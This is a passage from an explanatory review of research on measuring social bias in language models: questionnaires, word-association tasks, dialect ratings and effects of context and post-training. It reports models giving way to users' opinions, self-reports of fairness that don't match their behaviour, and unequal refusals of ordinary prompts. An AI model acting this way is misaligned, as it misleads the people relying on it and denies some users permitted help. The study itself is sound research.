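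The two results are compatible. GPT-4o seems to have had a preference among countries that showed only when it couldn't declare a tie. Mazeika and colleagues go too far in calling such preferences "deeply ingrained biases". But the neutral answer doesn't prove that the model had no preference, since post-training may have taught it to profess equality. Some real decisions also rule out a tie. If an employer asks a model to pick one of two equally good applicants, even a slight preference could decide who gets the job.

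Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence from outside the A-or-B format. They asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time. That is hard to explain as a habit of choosing a letter, but it doesn't show that the rankings of nationalities would also carry over to open questions.

### Self-reports and behaviour

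A questionnaire could pass all these checks and still not predict what a model does. Jung and colleagues tested for this by comparing the models' sexism scores with the reference letters the models wrote for men and women. They also compared the racism scores with the neighbourhoods the models recommended to Black and white users moving to large American cities, checking whether the white users were sent to better-off areas.

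The models with the lowest sexism and racism scores tended to show the most bias in these tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but repeatedly praised women's warmth in its letters for them, which can hurt a candidate for a job that calls for leadership. The study used one task for each prejudice and compared only 16 models, so it can't establish that lower questionnaire scores generally predict more bias, but it does show that a company shouldn't be reassured by a low score.

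Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, found a similar gap with personality tests. They gave 12 post-trained models questionnaires and behavioural tasks, including a version of the Implicit Association Test that included Black and white names. Only about 24 per cent of the links between the models' traits and their behaviour were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those ran in the direction expected from people, about what chance would produce. In people, for instance, better self-control goes with less stereotyping. The largest Qwen model did better, with 82 per cent of all its links running in the expected direction. A model might also have consistent links between traits and behaviour that differ from the human ones, which this comparison would count as failures.

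Han and colleagues also told models to be agreeable. The models then rated themselves as far more agreeable but were hardly more likely to give in to a user's opinion. A persona may therefore change how a model describes itself much more than how it behaves.

These tests may work poorly on chatbots because they ask about human life. "I like to go to parties" is an odd thing to ask a chatbot. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, avoided this problem by writing 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding needless disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five consistent traits, with alphas of at least 0.93.

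Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them on the same traits. The average correlation between the models' self-reports and the human ratings was only 0.09. Llama 4 Maverick's self-report, for example, placed it slightly below average in guardedness, but people rated it as much more guarded. The highest correlation was 0.40, for verbosity, and even that was uncertain because there were so few models.

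Three AI judges also rated all the replies. For responsiveness, which roughly means being a good assistant, the models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the AI ratings and 0.18 with the human ones. So a developer who used one model to check another's self-report could find support for a claim that people would reject.

These two studies, together with the results on letters and housing, make a strong case against using a model's self-report as evidence that it is fair, although neither study gave models a racism questionnaire.

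### What an indirect test measures

Researchers often use indirect measures to avoid this problem. In one common test, a model gets a list of words and two names and must assign one of the names to each word. Oldenhof and colleagues used it to study Straattaal ("street language"), a variety of Dutch that developed in multicultural cities and has its own words, such as "doekoe" for money. Each pair had one name common among people with a migration background, such as Samira, and one common among other Dutch people, such as Laura.

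All seven models tended to give the Straattaal words to the first kind of name. On a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means a complete one, they scored from 0.05 for Qwen3-30B to 0.87 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the Implicit Association Test, 83 Dutch speakers showed the same association. This similarity does not establish that the models have an implicit attitude, because people take that test with little time to think, while the models' version has no time limit.

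To find out what the untimed version measures, Oldenhof and colleagues gave it to 40 other Dutch speakers, who each took it four times. In 100 of the 160 tests, the person assigned every Straattaal word to the name associated with a migration background and every standard word to the other name. They had apparently noticed the two categories and followed a rule. If people complete the test by deliberate reasoning, a model's score on it is not evidence of an automatic or hidden reaction.

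Scores on direct and indirect tests were also more closely related in models than in people. The correlation between people's timed test scores and their stated views about who speaks Straattaal was 0.19, while the equivalent correlation among models was 0.58. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of test may draw on the same learned associations in a model, rather than on separate automatic and deliberate processes.

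An association isn't necessarily a prejudice. Someone who connects "doekoe" with Samira may just know who tends to use the word. The models' ratings of Straattaal also depended heavily on the role they were given. When prompted to answer as Straattaal speakers, all seven rated it more favourably than Standard Dutch.

### A bad test does not rule out a prejudice

Someone who thinks that models have prejudices can accept nearly all of this, because a flawed test doesn't show that models have none. Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that models have no dispositions, since tests designed for models might detect some that human questionnaires miss. They also found that each model's response bias was fairly stable across similar instruments. Models can therefore have stable tendencies, even if the one these questionnaires mostly detected is of little interest.

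Other methods have had more success. Lin describes a test that measured how models reacted to 5,000 neutral words instead of asking them about themselves. Its scores correlated at more than 0.85 with the sentiment of text the models wrote. Sentiment is much simpler than prejudice, but the result shows that a test suited to language models can predict part of their behaviour.

Lin also considers it a mistake to treat a stereotype from the training data as a model's own implicit attitude. This criticism is fair if the stereotype appears in only one kind of test, but a learned stereotype that lowers people's ratings in many different tasks is still a disposition.

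Jung and colleagues found prejudice in models' reference letters and housing advice, which involved no agree-or-disagree scale. This is evidence against the strongest form of the sceptical view, which holds that prejudice in models is only a product of questionnaires.

### What a sound test would need

These failures suggest what a test of prejudice would need before anyone relied on its scores:

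1. A definition of the prejudice that names the behaviour it should predict, such as lower ratings for job applicants who write in a dialect.
2. Items on which the prejudice and a response habit would lead to opposite answers. Reversing the scale for the whole test isn't enough, because Meyer and colleagues found the same problem when they did that. They suggest reversing it for half the items, which they haven't yet tried.
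3. Versions with and without a neutral option, and a report of both results.
4. Counterfactual pairs that differ only in the group marker, plus pairs that differ in something irrelevant, to show how much the scores vary anyway.
5. New wording, because models have probably seen the well-known questionnaires during training.
6. Several formats and prompts, which the researchers choose in advance. Testing a model is so cheap that someone could try dozens of prompts and publish only the one that gave a striking result. Khan and colleagues recommend registering the plan beforehand.
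7. Honest statistics. A thousand replies from one model are not the opinions of a thousand independent people.
8. Agreement with the model's behaviour on a separate task, with people doing at least some of the judging.
9. Sensitivity to real change. If researchers train a model to be more prejudiced, its score should rise.

The dialect experiments come much closer to this standard than the racism questionnaires do, because they use counterfactual pairs and several wordings. They are weakest on agreement between tasks, as models with stronger stereotypes did not always make harsher decisions.

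## Whether bias persists when the wording, setting or session changes

Even a well-designed test shows only how a model behaves under the conditions the tester chose. The four views imply different results when those conditions change. If a model has a prejudice of its own, the bias should keep its direction in most settings, though its size may vary. On the corpus view, the bias should vary with how freely writers stereotype in each setting. On the persona view, it should vary with the character the model is playing. If the bias is only a response habit, it should vary with the format of the question.

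Repeating the same prompt can't distinguish between the four views, because all four predict that a model will give much the same answers each time.

### What has to stay the same

Testers can check the stability of a bias in five ways, and a disposition doesn't have to pass all of them equally well.

| Check | What changes | What a disposition requires |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the prompt | Only the random draw of words | Similar rates over many runs, not the same answer every time |
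| Rephrasing the prompt | The wording | The same direction on average |
| Starting a new session | The earlier conversation | Bias that doesn't depend on that conversation |
| Changing the setting | The place, period, listener or task | The same direction in most relevant settings, though the size can vary |
| Changing the language | The language of the prompt | Nothing, unless the claim is that the bias holds in every language |

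A bias that disappears in one setting may only be suppressed there, just as a glass packed in foam may survive a fall and still be fragile. But if researchers explain every absence this way, no evidence could refute their claim that the bias exists. They therefore need to say in advance which settings should suppress it.

In psychology, test-retest reliability means that results stay stable when a test is repeated, and parallel-forms reliability means that they stay stable when it is reworded. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that researchers need to repeat a prompt even at a temperature of zero. Small numerical differences can change a reply, and a company may update its model without telling anyone.

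Repeating the same prompt also helps separate the effect of rewording from chance. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), at least one answer changed in 6.3 per cent of cases when an identical prompt was run three times, and in 10.5 per cent on average when the question was worded three different ways. More than half of the apparent effect of rewording could therefore be random variation. Still, the choice among five wordings moved each model's overall bias score by 5 to 14 percentage points, which is enough to matter when comparing two similar models.

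### The same task in a new session

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested whether behaviour survives a change of session. They gave 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, four tasks:

- **Risk:** choosing how many cards to turn over when some of them carry a penalty.
- **Sycophancy:** answering 52 moral dilemmas, then answering them again after the user disagrees.
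- **Honesty:** answering factual questions and stating a level of confidence twice.
- **Implicit bias:** assigning one of two groups, such as "Black" or "White", to each word in a list that mixes words like "peace" and "hostile".

The implicit bias task covered six subjects, including race, religion, and gender and careers. Before each task, the models filled in a questionnaire about how they intended to approach it. In the shared sessions, the questionnaire and the task were part of one conversation. In the separate sessions, the task began a new conversation, so the model couldn't see its earlier answers. The researchers repeated both versions under 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature and random seed.

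They then correlated each model's behaviour in the shared sessions with its behaviour in the separate ones. The average correlation was 0.98 for implicit bias, 0.45 for honesty, 0.41 for risk and −0.02 for sycophancy. No model's correlation for implicit bias was below 0.90.

The models' sycophancy depended on what was already in the conversation. Without a questionnaire, they gave way to the user on 55 per cent of the dilemmas. They almost never did so after a questionnaire about using independent judgement, and did so 43 per cent of the time after one about deferring when uncertain. The questionnaires apparently worked as instructions, although nobody had told the models to follow either policy.

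This influence had little effect on the word task, which is good evidence that the task's results come from something more lasting than the conversation. But the task's prompt was the same in both kinds of session, so the 0.98 doesn't show that the bias would persist with new wording or a different task. Oldenhof and colleagues found that people often solve a similar task by spotting the two categories and following a rule, and a model that did this would also get the same score every time. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning before answering can reduce bias on a very similar word task, so the score isn't fixed in every setting.

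Kocielnik and colleagues also had the models play 30 invented characters, among them a bus driver, a youth pastor and a cultural sensitivity trainer. Most models' stereotyping stayed near the top of the scale. This is only slight evidence against the persona view, because the researchers chose the characters for general variety and none was a bigot.

### Does trying to be fair make a model more biased?

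Kocielnik and colleagues also report that models that expressed a stronger intention to categorise words without bias went on to give more stereotyped answers, with an average correlation of −0.59 between intention and behaviour. They compare this to people's efforts to compensate for implicit bias, which sometimes persists or even grows when people try hard to suppress it. They suggest that safety training changed the models' explicit statements but left the underlying associations in place. They don't claim that the intention causes the bias.

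There is a simpler explanation, which lies in the scoring. Each model filled in two versions of the questionnaire, one about "unbiased categorisation" and the other about "fast intuitive categorisation". The researchers scored behaviour by how well it fitted the policy in question. A stereotyped answer therefore counted against a model under the unbiased policy and in its favour under the intuitive one. Here is what happens, with invented numbers, to a model whose answers never change:

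| Policy in the questionnaire | Stated intention to follow it (1 to 7) | Stereotyped answers | Fit with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased categorisation | 6.5 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Fast intuitive categorisation | 4.0 | 90% | 0.9 |

The stronger intention goes with the worse fit, so the correlation is negative. The model has made no effort of any kind.

The real data look much like this. Changing the policy had about four times as much effect on the models' ratings of how sensible and worthwhile it would be to follow as on their answers to the word task. When plotted, the results form two clusters, one for each policy, instead of a gradual trend. The separate sessions provide even stronger evidence. The word task there mentioned no policy, so a model's answers couldn't depend on which questionnaire it had filled in elsewhere, yet the correlation was −0.66. Compensating effort should have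 weakened once the model could no longer see its stated intention.

To avoid this problem, the researchers also compared differences in intention with differences in the raw bias scores. The correlation was 0.16, which is in the direction expected if models were making a compensating effort, but it accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation. The safest interpretation is that models readily say they intend to be fair, but saying so hardly affects their answers.

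### Other years, places and listeners

In *Contextual StereoSet*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the task the same and changed the setting. They gave 13 models a choice between a stereotyped completion, one that contradicts the stereotype and an unrelated one. Each prompt first set a scene by naming a country and a year, presenting the remark as gossip or as a direct statement, and describing an observer who was similar or dissimilar. Six models answered 50 items in 360 such contexts. In a larger test, eight models, including two from the first group, answered 4,229 items in 72 contexts.

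Setting the scene in 1990 instead of 2030 made models choose the stereotype more often. The increase was largest for Gemini Flash Lite, at 9 percentage points, and was statistically significant for four of the six models in the first test and all eight in the larger one. A dissimilar observer raised the rate of stereotyped choices by 13 points for DeepSeek v3.2 and 12 points for Grok 4.1, but left it almost unchanged for Claude Haiku 4.5.

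Fifty items may be too few to give a reliable figure for Grok. In the larger test, its observer effect was slightly below zero on the same kind of item and reached 6.5 points only on another kind.

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that bias "is not a fixed property of a model" but a relation between the model and its context. Their results support a weaker claim, that the setting changed the strength of the bias but not its direction. In the first test, the models' average rates of choosing the stereotype were between 70 and 80 per cent. DeepSeek's rate varied widely across combinations of country and year, from 60 to 76 per cent, but it chose the stereotype more than half the time in every one.

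It is also debatable whether this tendency is a prejudice. The prompt asked which option "most people would consider typical", and most people in 1990 probably held more stereotypes than people will in 2030. A well-informed and fair respondent might show the same difference. Basu and Chakraborty accept that the test may measure knowledge of stereotypes, but argue that unstable answers would still affect any product built on them.

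### How one average can hide three patterns

Models can behave very differently even when their average bias is steady. Suppose three models rate islanders and mainlanders on a five-point scale in four settings. The invented figures below show how many points lower each model rates the islanders, so a negative number means it rates them higher.

| Setting | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
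| Job reference | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| School report | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Gossip | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Story set in 1950 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| **Average** | **0.4** | **0.4** | **0.4** |

If a tester repeats the whole exercise a week later and gets the same figures, all three models have perfectly stable averages. Models B and C also have perfectly stable patterns across the four settings, so their scores would correlate at 1 between the two weeks.

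Model A has a general disposition to rate islanders lower. Model B has the same disposition, but some settings bring it out and others suppress it. Model C has no general disposition, because its preference reverses when the setting changes. An employer who used Model C only to write references would find it biased in favour of islanders.

The average also depends on which settings the tester includes. If the test included only gossip and the old story, Model B would score 0.75 and Model C 1.1. A single bias score is therefore a poor guide to a particular use unless the test included that use. DeepSeek's results across countries and years look like a mild version of Model B. Claude Haiku 4.5 is closer to Model A across observers, with a high but steady rate of stereotyped choices.

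### A sentence about somebody else

The best evidence of instability comes from a much smaller change. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) had five open models fill a blank with a masculine or feminine pronoun in 360 sentences. In one sentence, a mechanic called to tell a customer that "BLANK had completed the repair", with nothing to indicate the mechanic's gender.

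When the sentences appeared on their own, the choice of pronoun in four of the five models correlated, as expected, with people's ratings of how feminine each role is. The researchers then added a sentence before each one, using "her" or a masculine pronoun for the other person, here the customer. The correlation with the stereotypes weakened or disappeared, with Llama 3.1 8B keeping a weaker one after masculine pronouns. In most models, the customer's pronoun now predicted the mechanic's better than anything else the researchers measured. Unrelated sentences without pronouns usually had much less effect.

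The models might simply have been repeating the pronoun they had just read. To find out, Kumar and colleagues tested whether the answers could be explained by a fixed tendency for each blank, which the earlier pronoun pushed up or down. No such explanation fitted the answers in 19 per cent of sentence pairs for Qwen 2.5 7B, and in as many as 52 per cent for Phi-4. The researchers infer that in these cases the model constructs the bias afresh each time, rather than having a stable bias that context shifts.

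This seriously undermines treating a stereotype score from isolated sentences as a fact about a model, but it's a weaker argument against dispositions in general. Even in the isolated sentences, the stereotypes predicted little, usually less than the order in which the prompt listed the two pronouns. A strong cue can override a slight tendency without showing that the tendency doesn't exist. And if an earlier "her" makes a model choose "she" for nearly every role, its answers no longer vary enough to correlate with anything else.

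The order of the options also affected the deeper analysis. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, more than a quarter of the pairs showed the irreducible dependence on context with one order, but only 3 per cent did with the other. Some of the apparent sensitivity to context may therefore be the kind of response bias that affects questionnaires. The researchers also did not test people, and a nearby pronoun might influence their guesses too.

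### Dialects side by side

Dialect bias holds its direction better. Kondapally and colleagues used the 2,019 pairs of tweets from the Hofmann experiments and had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini rate them from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The models rated each tweet alone in one condition and saw both versions together in the other. For each trait, the researchers calculated

d = mean difference between the paired ratings / standard deviation of those differences

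By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

When the models rated the tweets separately, all three gave the standard version higher scores on the positive traits and lower scores on the negative ones. The effect size (d) was between 0.59 and 0.69 for being articulate, but below 0.2 in every model for determination. Most of the gaps grew when the models rated the two versions together. DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes grew by an average of 52 per cent, and the few effects that changed direction had been close to zero.

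People do something similar when they grade two essays together, because comparing the essays draws attention to differences and the scale gives the grader a way to record them. The ratings are therefore consistent with a disposition that comparison strengthens. They are less reassuring for employers, who usually choose between applicants by comparing them, because testing one text at a time would underestimate the bias.

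Other versions of Llama showed bias in the same direction, but the effects were smaller in the side-by-side test. Naming the dialect increased the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini when they compared two tweets, but reduced the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama when they rated one tweet at a time.

### Stating a race and sounding like a group

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) studied how models respond to a user's stated identity or dialect. They asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 VL 8B to complete 2,219 openings taken from Wikipedia articles on gender, race, religion and politics. The user either claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive, or gave no identity and wrote the instruction in African American English, Singapore English or standard English.

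When users stated their race, Gemma refused Black users 7.5 percentage points more often than white users. Its refusal rates for African American English and standard English differed by only 0.6 points. Qwen never refused anyone.

The dialect probably isn't a way round the model's safety rules, although Haq and Saldías describe it as a "jailbreak". Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were outright ones on policy grounds, and white users who stated their race got the largest share of those. The other 98 per cent were evasions, such as requests for the full prompt. Gemma may have had trouble interpreting a personal introduction followed by half a sentence, though this wouldn't explain why it had trouble more often when the introduction included the word "Black".

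The tone of the replies changed in the opposite direction. A classifier estimated how negatively each reply portrayed its subject, on a scale from 0 to 1. Replies to users who said they were Black were 0.005 less negative than replies to white users, and replies to the dialect were 0.006 more negative than replies to standard English. Both differences are tiny. The dialect appeared in just one artificial instruction, beginning "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", so the results may not apply to people who speak it.

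Still, a single attitude towards Black people wouldn't easily explain why stating a race brings more refusals and gentler text while the dialect brings neither. Two separate habits, each tied to one cue, would explain it more easily. The difference between cues also varies by model. In *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), all eight open models showed more bias when the prompt only hinted at a person's group than when it stated the group, while three closed models showed almost none in either case.

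### Changing the language

Studies of whether bias persists across languages seem to contradict each other because they held different things constant. In *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026), models rated people from 34 Chinese regions for warmth and competence, first in Chinese and then in English. The rankings in the two languages correlated at 0.75 or more for every model, and at over 0.90 for the competence ratings of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. GLM-5.2 gave lower scores in English but ranked the regions in much the same order. Basu and Chakraborty found no significant change when they translated their items into Hindi and Chinese.

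In *StereoTales* (2026), by contrast, models wrote more freely, and the language of the prompt changed which groups they stereotyped. The paper calls them "cultural chameleons" that adopt whichever bias is most prominent in that language. Both results can be true if a model gives similar answers about a given group in any language but brings up different groups in each one.

The size of a bias often changes with the language even when its direction doesn't. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) compared 11 models in English and Mandarin on 15 pairs of scenarios. Nine pairs showed bias in the same direction in both languages, three showed it in opposite directions, and three showed none. Gender bias was about twice as large in Mandarin, and racial bias about twice as large in English. *From Language to Country to Valence* (Sun, 2026) used posts by local Reddit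 users instead of translations and found the largest gender imbalance in Spanish and the largest racial imbalance in German. Religion produced the greatest imbalance in every model and language.

*The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) reports that regional stereotypes vary more between languages than gender stereotypes do. The corpus view explains this well, since people joke about their own country's regions mostly in their own language, while stereotypes about men and women appear almost everywhere. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly attributes differences between English and Swahili to which words appear together in each language's web text. However, low bias scores in less common languages can be misleading. On test items written for Swahili, Basu and Chakraborty's models almost never chose the stereotype, probably because their Swahili was poor.

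### Disposition or context

The dialect ratings are the strongest evidence here for a disposition. Their direction stayed the same whether the models saw one tweet or two, and the Hofmann experiments had already produced similar results across several wordings. The regional rankings also support a disposition, since changing the language removes the exact phrases a model might be repeating.

The pronoun choices and Gemma's refusals favour the explanation that context triggers the bias, because a small change to the prompt removed most of the effect in both cases. In the pronoun test, the cue that replaced the stereotype had nothing to do with the person. The freely written stereotypes that change with the language also favour this explanation.

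The results from the word task and *Contextual StereoSet* fit both accounts. An association that returns in every session could be a prejudice or a rule for sorting words. A model that stereotypes more when a prompt is set in 1990 could have that tendency itself or could be describing the period accurately. None of these studies compared characters with opposite views on race, which would be the most direct test of the persona view.

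## Whether safety training removes bias or only its open expression

Most of the biases that held steady across settings were found in chatbots that had already gone through post-training, which evidently had not removed them. Post-training may have weakened these biases, or changed only what the models write when someone asks about race. It could even have made some of them worse, if it taught the models to overlook race where it matters.

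Post-training makes replies that annotators dislike less likely after prompts that the model processes much like those in the training examples. The question "Are Black people more violent than white people?" resembles many of those examples, but a request to write "black" or "white" next to "grenade" and "wallet" looks like a word puzzle, and perhaps no annotator has ever marked down an answer to one. This would explain why Hofmann and colleagues found that overt stereotypes improved between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 while covert ones barely changed.

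### A word association task for chatbots

GPT-4 did very well on the standard bias tests of its day. One of them uses questions that the accompanying text can't settle, such as which of two unemployed people didn't work hard enough to keep their job. GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98 per cent of the time, as Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They then gave GPT-4 a written version of the Implicit Association Test, in which the model must write one of two labels, such as "girl" or "boy", after each word in a randomly ordered list.

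Call the labels a and b, and call the words that a stereotype links with them A and B. The score is

bias = N(a, A) / [N(a, A) + N(a, B)] + N(b, B) / [N(b, A) + N(b, B)] − 1

where N(a, A) is the number of words from A that the model labelled a. The score is 1 if every answer follows the stereotype, −1 if every answer contradicts it, and 0 if there is no lean either way. Here is how GPT-4 labelled 14 school subjects in one reply:

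| | "girl" | "boy" |
|---|---|---|
| Arts and humanities | 5 | 2 |
| Science and mathematics | 2 | 5 |

The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. (Another worked example in the paper divides by the number of words in each category and gets 0.29, where the printed formula would give 0.35. The two methods agree whenever both labels get the same number of words.)

The researchers tested eight post-trained models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average, the models showed bias on 19 of them. Bias scores were highest for race. In one reply, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. Larger models tended to be more biased than smaller ones.

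A second task tested the models' decisions. The model wrote short profiles of two people, such as a married couple called Julia and Ben, and then chose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. The score is the share of choices that follow the stereotype, so 0.5 means no bias. The models were again biased on 19 of the 21 subjects, though less strongly. GPT-4 tended to recommend Black candidates for secretarial jobs and white candidates for executive ones. The models refused to answer about 20 per cent of the decision prompts but none of the word lists, which suggests that the word task seldom triggers what they learned about prejudice in post-training.

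GPT-4's scores on the word task also predicted its decisions. The odds of a discriminatory choice were about 2.7 times as high at the maximum bias score as at a score of no bias. But for this analysis Bai and colleagues put both tasks in one prompt, so GPT-4's own word list was part of the context for its decision. The link might be weaker if the tasks were given in separate conversations.

Both tasks force a choice, which can turn a slight preference into a high score, and the researchers warn against comparing the scores with people's. They also tested only finished models, so their results show that bias remained after post-training, but not whether post-training had reduced it, increased it or left it unchanged.

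### The same task with "transgender" and "cisgender"

In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026) used the same method with the labels "transgender" and "cisgender" (not transgender). They drew up eight categories of good and bad words with advice from transgender people, and tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, in English and Spanish. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but on the word task most scores leaned against transgender people in both languages, most consistently for words about appearance, risk and truthfulness.

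Some of this may be knowledge of the world, since many texts describe the dangers transgender people face. That could explain the words about risk, but it doesn't explain the words about truthfulness well.

Hirsch and colleagues also had the models allocate single medical appointments. The OpenAI and Gemini models favoured transgender patients for HIV tests and mental health clinics, while most models favoured cisgender patients for gynaecology. Asking for an explanation narrowed the gap in gynaecology for several models. It had little effect on the gap for HIV tests, and it strengthened the preference for transgender patients for mental health appointments.

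### Aligned but blind

Researchers need to test the same model before and after post-training to isolate its effect. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Aligned but Blind*, using the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B. They wrote 9,232 prompts in matched pairs. The indirect prompt in each pair asked the model to assign "black" and "white" to two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", using each label once. The direct prompt asked how strongly the model agreed that black is more related to one word and white to the other. The words covered weapons, guilt and general unpleasantness.

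Post-training cut the rate of biased answers to the direct prompts from 49.6 to 8.1 per cent. But on the indirect prompts, the model paired "black" with the bad word 91.4 per cent of the time after post-training, up from 64.1 per cent before. An unbiased model would do so 50 per cent of the time.

Part of that rise may have occurred because the base model often guessed. Base models are bad at following instructions, and a model that often guesses will score close to 50 per cent whatever associations it has. Guessing would explain the whole rise only if the base model guessed on about two thirds of the prompts and otherwise answered just as the finished model did. That seems like a lot of guessing, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

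Sun and colleagues have a different explanation, which is that the finished model no longer reads "black" and "white" as races unless the context makes this plain. They looked for evidence inside a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, by a method called activation patching:

1. They asked the model whether a neutral filler word referred to race or colour, and recorded the probability of each answer.
2. They recorded the model's internal activity at the words "black" and "white" while it read one of the word association prompts.
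3. They asked the first question again, but replaced the filler word's activity with the recorded activity.
4. They measured how far each probability moved, and repeated this with activity from every layer of the network.

The "race blind score" is the average change in the probability of "color" minus the average change in the probability of "race". A positive score means the model treated the words more as colours.

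| Labels in the word task | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| "black" and "white" | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| The same, with an instruction to treat them purely as colours | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Names such as DeShawn and Jake | −0.038 | −0.345 |

The base model leaned very slightly towards a racial reading throughout. The post-trained model treated "black" and "white" as colours whether or not the prompt instructed it to, yet it clearly associated the names with race. The researchers infer that a model's learned restraint depends on its representing race, so the restraint isn't triggered when the model treats "black" as a colour.

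The model they looked inside fits this account badly in one respect. The post-trained 8B model gave biased answers to 61.1 per cent of the direct prompts, so it had little restraint that an awareness of race could trigger. In another test, the researchers had models describe their own internal activity in words. Post-training cut the number of descriptions that mentioned race by 74 per cent on indirect prompts. It also cut them by 60 per cent on direct prompts, even though it had made the larger model much fairer on those. So fewer mentions of race don't always lead to more bias.

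### Making the model notice race

If the model is biased because it does not represent race, making it do so should reduce the bias. Sun and colleagues tested this on the 8B model in two ways. In one, they recorded the model's activity while it processed "Race: black and white", then inserted that activity while it processed the word association prompts. The rate of biased pairings fell from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent. The insertion worked best in the early layers and had almost no effect in the late ones, as one would expect if early layers determine a word's meaning and later layers use that meaning to produce a response.

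The researchers then retrained the model on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" referred to race. Retraining only the early layers reduced biased pairings to 42.3 per cent, slightly below an even split, and biased answers to the direct prompts from 61.1 to 11.5 per cent. Retraining all the layers reduced biased answers to the direct prompts to 0.5 per cent, but the model then failed to give a proper answer about 17 per cent of the time.

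The retraining reduced the bias more than the insertion did, but it is weaker evidence for the theory. One of the training examples explains that Black and white employees often experience workplace ethics policies differently because of "disparities in enforcement and corporate bias". Such examples teach a model both that "black" can mean a race and that racial unfairness is a subject to raise, and either lesson could have reduced the bias. The insertion taught the model nothing, so it is a cleaner test of the theory. It removed slightly more than half of the bias, measured as the distance from an even 50 per cent split.

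The theory points to a real risk in training models to ignore race. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a model avoids judging people by their group but also discards useful information they have given about themselves. The paper describes this as replacing the bias of "being judged worse" with that of "not being counted".

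### Is a colour word a person?

One objection to the 91.4 per cent figure is that a model that pairs "black" with "horrible" may be following English uses of the colour word, which have nothing to do with people. "Black" is negative in "black mood", "blackmail" and "black market", while a "white lie" is a harmless one.

The study's data support the objection. Telling the model to treat the words purely as colours left its score almost unchanged, at 93.6 per cent. Replacing them with Black and white men's names lowered it to 38.5 per cent, so the model gave the bad word to the white name more often than to the Black one. Sun and colleagues' explanation also largely supports the objection, because a model that reads "black" as a colour isn't judging Black people when it pairs the word with "grenade".

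They reply that an association counts as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial, whatever the speaker meant. That is a fair standard for output that people will read, because a Black teenager who sees the list can't tell which meaning the model's output reflects. But it's the wrong standard for deciding whether the model has a prejudice, and the names are much better evidence on that question than the colour words.

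The objection doesn't explain all the evidence of covert bias. Bai and colleagues also found some bias with African names, though much less than with "black". Their gender tests and the transgender study used labels that have no colour meaning. In their hiring task, the candidates were clearly people, and GPT-4 still gave the Black candidate the lower job. This result also counts against the theory that bias comes from overlooking race, since race was obvious in that task.

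### Evidence that training does reduce bias

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024), the largest study of ordinary chatbot use, found that training helped. It tested whether ChatGPT treats users differently because of their names, which it can store and use in later chats. The researchers took the first message of real chats and generated replies to it under different names, such as Ashley and Anthony. They then used a language model to judge whether the difference between two replies reinforced a harmful stereotype. To allow for chance, they subtracted the rate of differences that went against the stereotype from the rate of those that followed it.

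Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1 per cent of pairs on a random sample of English prompts. They were most common when users asked for a story, where the rate for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2 per cent. The researchers also compared four models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that rewards preferred replies. Biases were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller in the finished models.

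When users named Melissa and Anthony typed "What is 44:4", an early version of GPT-4o mini gave Melissa an answer about a ratio of adults to infants and Anthony one about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model divided 44 by 4 and gave both of them 11. It may have become fairer here mainly by becoming better at answering the question, since correct answers leave little room for a stereotype.

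A name is an indirect cue and few of these users were asking about gender, so the result is evidence against the idea that training works only on direct questions. The evidence is weaker for race, because the judging model agreed closely with human raters on gender stereotypes but less well on racial ones. OpenAI was also assessing its own product, using private chats that outsiders can't check.

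Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) found a similar difference between base and post-trained models in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*. They had 77 models complete sentences that began with words such as "We are". Completions from nearly all the base models favoured the speaker's own group and disparaged outsiders, but this was true of only some of the post-trained models.

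### Reasoning before answering

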